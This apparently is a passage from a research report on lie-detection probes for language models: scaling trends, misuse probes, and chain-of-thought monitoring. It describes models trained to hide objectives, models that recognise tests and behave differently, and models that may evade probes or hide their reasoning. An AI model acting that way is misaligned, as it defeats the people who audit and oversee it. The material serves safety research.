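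The comparison by size is less secure because the models were steered at different relative depths. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model 41% of the way up the network, after finding that this gave clearer results than the layer on which its autoencoder was trained. They steered the 8B model 59% of the way up, which left a smaller share of its layers for a recovery. Depth alone can't explain the difference, because Gemma 2 27B rarely corrected itself when steered 48% of the way up. But the comparison includes only one model above 27 billion parameters, and smaller models may also recover without an explicit correction in their output, which the measure would miss.

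Training can teach a model the verbal habit of self-correction without making its corrections more successful. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on invented examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer didn't change.

Self-correction, in which a model recovers from steering, may make the model harder for an attacker to manipulate through its activations, but it may also undo steering that a developer uses to make the model more honest. Nobody has yet shown either effect. McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards unrelated topics and excluded the more abstract features, because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. Honesty and refusal are abstract too, so the 3.8% rate probably overstates how often Llama 3.3 70B would resist steering that matters for safety.

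## What the trends in open models suggest for frontier systems

Outside researchers can't record the activations of closed models such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so they learn about directions in those models by extending the trends in open models or from results that the developers choose to publish. The open-model trends are too noisy to predict how well a deception probe would work on a particular closed model. According to published results, probes that detect harmful requests work well enough for Google to use them in Gemini, but a kind of deception probe that did very well on an open model did poorly on one of Anthropic's models.

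### Extending the open-model trends

Nordby and colleagues found that a probe's AUROC rises by about 5% for each tenfold increase in parameters. If each tenfold increase adds 0.05, a probe that scores 0.90 on a model with 100 billion parameters would score 0.95 at a trillion parameters and 1.00 at 10 trillion. The trend would have to stop there because AUROC cannot exceed 1.00.

It is more plausible to extend the trend using the bell-curve formula, AUROC = Φ(d / √2), because d, the distance between lies and honest answers, has no upper limit. Going from 0.75 to 0.80 raises d by 0.24, but going from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it by 0.51, so a straight line in AUROC would require larger and larger gains in d. If d instead rises by 0.24 with every tenfold increase in parameters, the probe's AUROC goes from 0.90 to 0.93 at a trillion parameters and 0.95 at 10 trillion.

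Under the same formula, a probe that flags 1% of honest answers catches a share Φ(d − 2.33) of the lies, which is 30% at an AUROC of 0.90, 39% at 0.93 and 50% at 0.95. So even if the trend holds, this probe would miss half the lies in a model of 10 trillion parameters.

It is also hard to place a frontier model on the horizontal axis, because frontier developers rarely publish parameter counts. Cooney and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which can score any model people can query. But Artificial Analysis has since moved to a new version of the index, so a newer model's score can't be compared directly with the scores in the study.

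Even if we knew a frontier model's position on the capability index, we could predict the probe's accuracy only roughly. The four most capable models in the study have index scores of 50 to 54, and the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on them ranges from 0.83 to 0.94. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, that means it catches between 67% and 89% of lies. Accuracy varies more among slightly less capable models, from 0.72 on MiniMax M2 (index 36) to 0.95 on GLM-4.7 (index 42). Accuracy on an untested frontier model could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.72 and 0.95. All of these results are for lies that a prompt asks for.

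The trends for refusal and truth give less basis for predictions about frontier systems. As models got larger, refusal became easier to ablate in Qwen 2.5 but harder in Qwen3, and the published comparisons of truth probes stop at 70 billion parameters. Ablation requires access to the model's activations or weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model unless its weights leak.

### A deception probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku

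Anthropic published the most direct test of the Apollo method on a closed model in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025). Wang, Treutlein and colleagues trained probes on Claude 3.5 Haiku with simple pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, then tested them on Apollo's role-play conversations. With the settings closest to Apollo's, the AUROC was 0.696, compared with the 0.964 Apollo reported for Llama 3.3 70B. By the bell-curve formula, a probe with an AUROC of 0.696 would catch about 5% of lies at a 1% false positive rate.

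Reading only the last token of each reply raised the best AUROC to 0.816, which is somewhat optimistic because it is the highest score from a search over layers and training settings. Adding a follow-up question about whether the model had lied, and reading the activations at the answer, didn't help overall.

The comparison with Llama may be unfair. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the role-play replies in Apollo's test set, so the Llama probe was apparently tested on the model's own lies, while the Haiku probe was tested on text that Haiku hadn't written. Probes can generalise worse to text their model didn't write. But the team also used lies that Claude had told under pressure, and those results were discouraging too.

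The hardest test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Anthropic had trained this model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. Probes generalised poorly to the model's lies about its goals, and the team stopped working on the probes.

The same type of probe tends to do better on more capable open models, so size or capability alone probably doesn't explain the Haiku result. Haiku's training, the test data or the layer probed could be responsible.

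Simpler methods did better in the Anthropic study. Wang and colleagues used five test settings, three of which had models fine-tuned to lie or hide something. When they showed a model its own statements and asked whether these contained falsehoods, the average AUROC was 0.82. This rose to 0.88 when they first fine-tuned the model on examples of honest answers.

Steering the model towards honesty before asking the same question gave only 0.54. The team built the steering vector from a single pair of replies, a confession and a denial, and tried it at one middle layer with strengths between 1 and 2. This is a limited test of steering, and Wang and colleagues warn that methods with negative results might work better with more development. They also report that probing and steering have been useful in alignment audits of frontier models, where auditors look for unwanted goals or behaviour.

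A more specific direction is a sparse-autoencoder feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The team used it to detect every wrong answer the model gave when the question implied a harmful purpose. The feature tracks whether an answer is correct, which matches honesty here only because the team kept questions the model could answer. It would miss a lie about the model's own goals, where there are no options to choose from.

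### Probes for misuse

Google and Anthropic have both published better results for probes that detect misuse. These probes look for dangerous requests or replies, whether or not the model believes what it says.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with language models that classified the same requests. The table gives percentages. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

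| Detector | Overall error | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks over several turns | Missed known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 6.18 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 70.48 |
| Google's selected probe | 2.64 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71 | 55.41 | 27.41 | 10.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 8.74 |

The linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens, as Apollo's does, and it misses nearly every attack in a long prompt. The long prompts contain whole codebases and come close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute the score of a short request.

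The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network and then uses ten attention heads to weigh the tokens, so it isn't a single direction. Google trained it only on short prompts, but it also works on long ones. Training a simpler probe directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

The improved probe still fails on some new data. It missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. But the probe needs much less compute because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run a language model over the same request. Passing only the 8% of requests that the probe was unsure about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, although the error bars overlap.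 These findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Anthropic uses probes in a similar cascade to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe on Claude's activations screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The team ran the system on real traffic without acting on its verdicts, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. An earlier system without probes had refused 0.38%.

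The new system also cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the team's single large classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single jailbreak that made the system answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The testers attacked the whole system, so this result doesn't show how well the linear probe would do without the second stage.

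Misuse is much easier for a probe to detect than deception. Experts can label a request as an attack by reading it, so developers can collect thousands of examples and retrain the probe when it misses something. Whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes, and a lie may read exactly like an honest answer. The misuse results show that a simple probe can extract useful information from frontier models at a low false positive rate, but not that it can detect what a model believes.

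### Do larger models know when they are being tested?

Developers usually measure a probe's accuracy in tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. If it increases with model size, test results would be least trustworthy for the largest models.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claim that it does. They report a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. A power law has the form

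y = aNᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants, so each doubling of N multiplies y by the same factor. Here y is the distance of a probe's AUROC from 0.5. The probe is a difference in means between 203 matched pairs of test-like and everyday prompts. The team applied it to 400 other prompts that came from either tests or ordinary use, and kept the best layer for each model.

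The published evidence doesn't establish a power law. The text gives no values for a and b and no measure of fit, and the line in the main chart is a smoothed trend. An AUROC can differ from 0.5 by at most 0.5, so a rising power law must also break down at some size. The team excluded the Qwen family because its results were anomalous and its models might have been trained on test data. The text names only ten other models. Among them, only Gemma 3 comes in more than two sizes, and its largest model is an outlier.

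Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the measurement with more sizes per family and included Qwen. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test:

| Model | Best probe AUROC | Depth of best layer (0 to 1) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
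| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

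The AUROC rises and falls in Qwen 2.5 and declines steadily in Gemma 2. The highest value comes from a model with 1 billion parameters, which gave usable answers to only 60% of the direct questions and did no better than guessing on those. Manek also found no sign that the models had memorised the test. They couldn't complete its questions from the opening words, and its text was less predictable to them than similar text. These results weaken the case for leaving Qwen out.

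The best layer moves from near the top of the network in small models to near the bottom in large ones. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the difference between tests and ordinary use more abstractly, and earlier. The result for at least one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, has a simpler explanation. This model has 48 layers, so the best layer's depth of 0.021 makes it the first, and Manek recorded the activations before each layer's attention step. By that count, the best probe reads the vectors of individual tokens before the model has combined them, so it can only be using which words occur in the prompt.

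So the probe studies may mostly measure how much a prompt looks like a test, and they give little reason to expect evaluation awareness to scale predictably with model size. What frontier models write is better evidence of awareness. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's report on its safety tests of the model, describes three scenarios that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes (quoted in Willison, 2025). In all three, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic expected that the model was also aware of this when it didn't write it, and withheld the full results because it didn't trust them to represent real situations.

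The same awareness could distort tests of a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues describe a model that recognises such a test and lies obviously during it, saving subtler lies for real use. If a probe caught 83% of the lies in the test and 31% outside it, its developers would report 83%. A milder problem doesn't require a strategic model. Developers often set a probe's threshold using replies to everyday requests, and if the activations differ between everyday use and tests, the threshold will be wrong for one of them.

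Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of this problem in lie detection. They think it may be easier to handle there than in other safety tests, because researchers can easily check whether a model has evaded a detector. A team could therefore train a model to evade the detector as well as possible and measure the detector's worst-case performance. It is unclear whether anyone could do this and still verify what the model believes.

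### Reading the chain of thought instead

A judge that reads the model's reasoning was the only detector in AISI's study that still worked well on trained lies, partly because AISI had built its models to reason openly about what they were hiding. Wang and colleagues' study at Anthropic suggests that access to the reasoning helps a lot only if the model writes down what it is hiding. In three of their settings, where the lying models were versions of Claude Sonnet 3.7, they gave a classifier the reasoning as well as the answer. The AUROC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96 for lies under pressure, from 0.80 to 0.84 for lies about a secret instruction, and from 0.64 to 0.66 for deliberate mistakes in mathematics.

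A judge still has one advantage over a probe because it can use the context. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that in a lie-detection contest, all five linear probes ranked lies below honest answers on at least one dataset unlike their training data. The judge could follow the whole conversation and use its own knowledge to estimate what the other model knew. Such estimates may stop working when the other model knows more than the judge.

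Monitoring a model's reasoning may also become harder as models improve. AISI didn't instruct its models to hide anything in their reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues warn that more capable models may be better able to control what they write in it. A probe doesn't rely on the written reasoning, so it could catch some cases that a judge misses, although nobody has shown this for trained lies.

Cost is another reason to keep both the probe and the judge. Running a strong judge on every reply is expensive, and the misuse systems at Google and Anthropic use a probe to choose which replies to send to one. For deception, this would work only if the probe rarely missed a lie, because replies the probe clears never reach the judge.

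### AISI's two hopes for lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues describe a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several tools that auditors use to look for bad behaviour, and it can be useful even if what it detects is only correlated with lying. Under the strong hope, it supports confident claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

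The argument for the weak hope is that we want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. A model could also have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and even a perfect lie detector would not reveal it. The argument for the strong hope is that the most dangerous plans may require a model to know its goal and pursue it consistently over many conversations. One harmful act can be a one-time mistake, but evidence of a harmful goal behind it suggests that more will follow.

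The weak hope is plausible at frontier scale. Probes already do this job for misuse, and the use of probing and steering in audits also supports it. For deception, probes will have to compete with simpler methods. When Wang and colleagues added an honesty prompt and sampled four answers to each question, at least one answer was honest about as often as a single answer from their best honesty-trained model. Auditors who can check a confession may learn more by asking several times than by using a probe.

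The evidence doesn't support the strong hope. Suppose auditors think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, which it would always deny. They ask about it, the model denies it, and the detector doesn't flag the denial. The chance that the goal exists is then

P = 0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8 × 0.99)

where m is the share of lies that the detector misses, and the detector passes 99% of honest answers. A balanced accuracy of 0.65, the median of AISI's own probe on trained lies, corresponds to m = 0.69 if the detector does pass 99% of honest answers. P is then about 15%, so the test has hardly changed the auditors' minds.

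The best single-layer detector scored 0.91 on the open model GLM-5.1. At that score, m is 0.17 and P is about 4%, which would just meet the 95% standard. But the score comes from lies the model was prompted to tell, and if the auditors start from a 50% chance instead of 20%, P is again about 15%. Cooney and colleagues judge 0.91 insufficient for the strong hope.

A better score on the same test wouldn't be enough either, because the strong hope requires m to be right for lies that nobody has examples of, told by a model more capable than the ones in the test. AISI proposes estimating m through contests in which one team trains models to lie and another tries to catch them. The first team would need to put as much pressure on the detector as a frontier developer's training might by accident, but with far less computing power and data.
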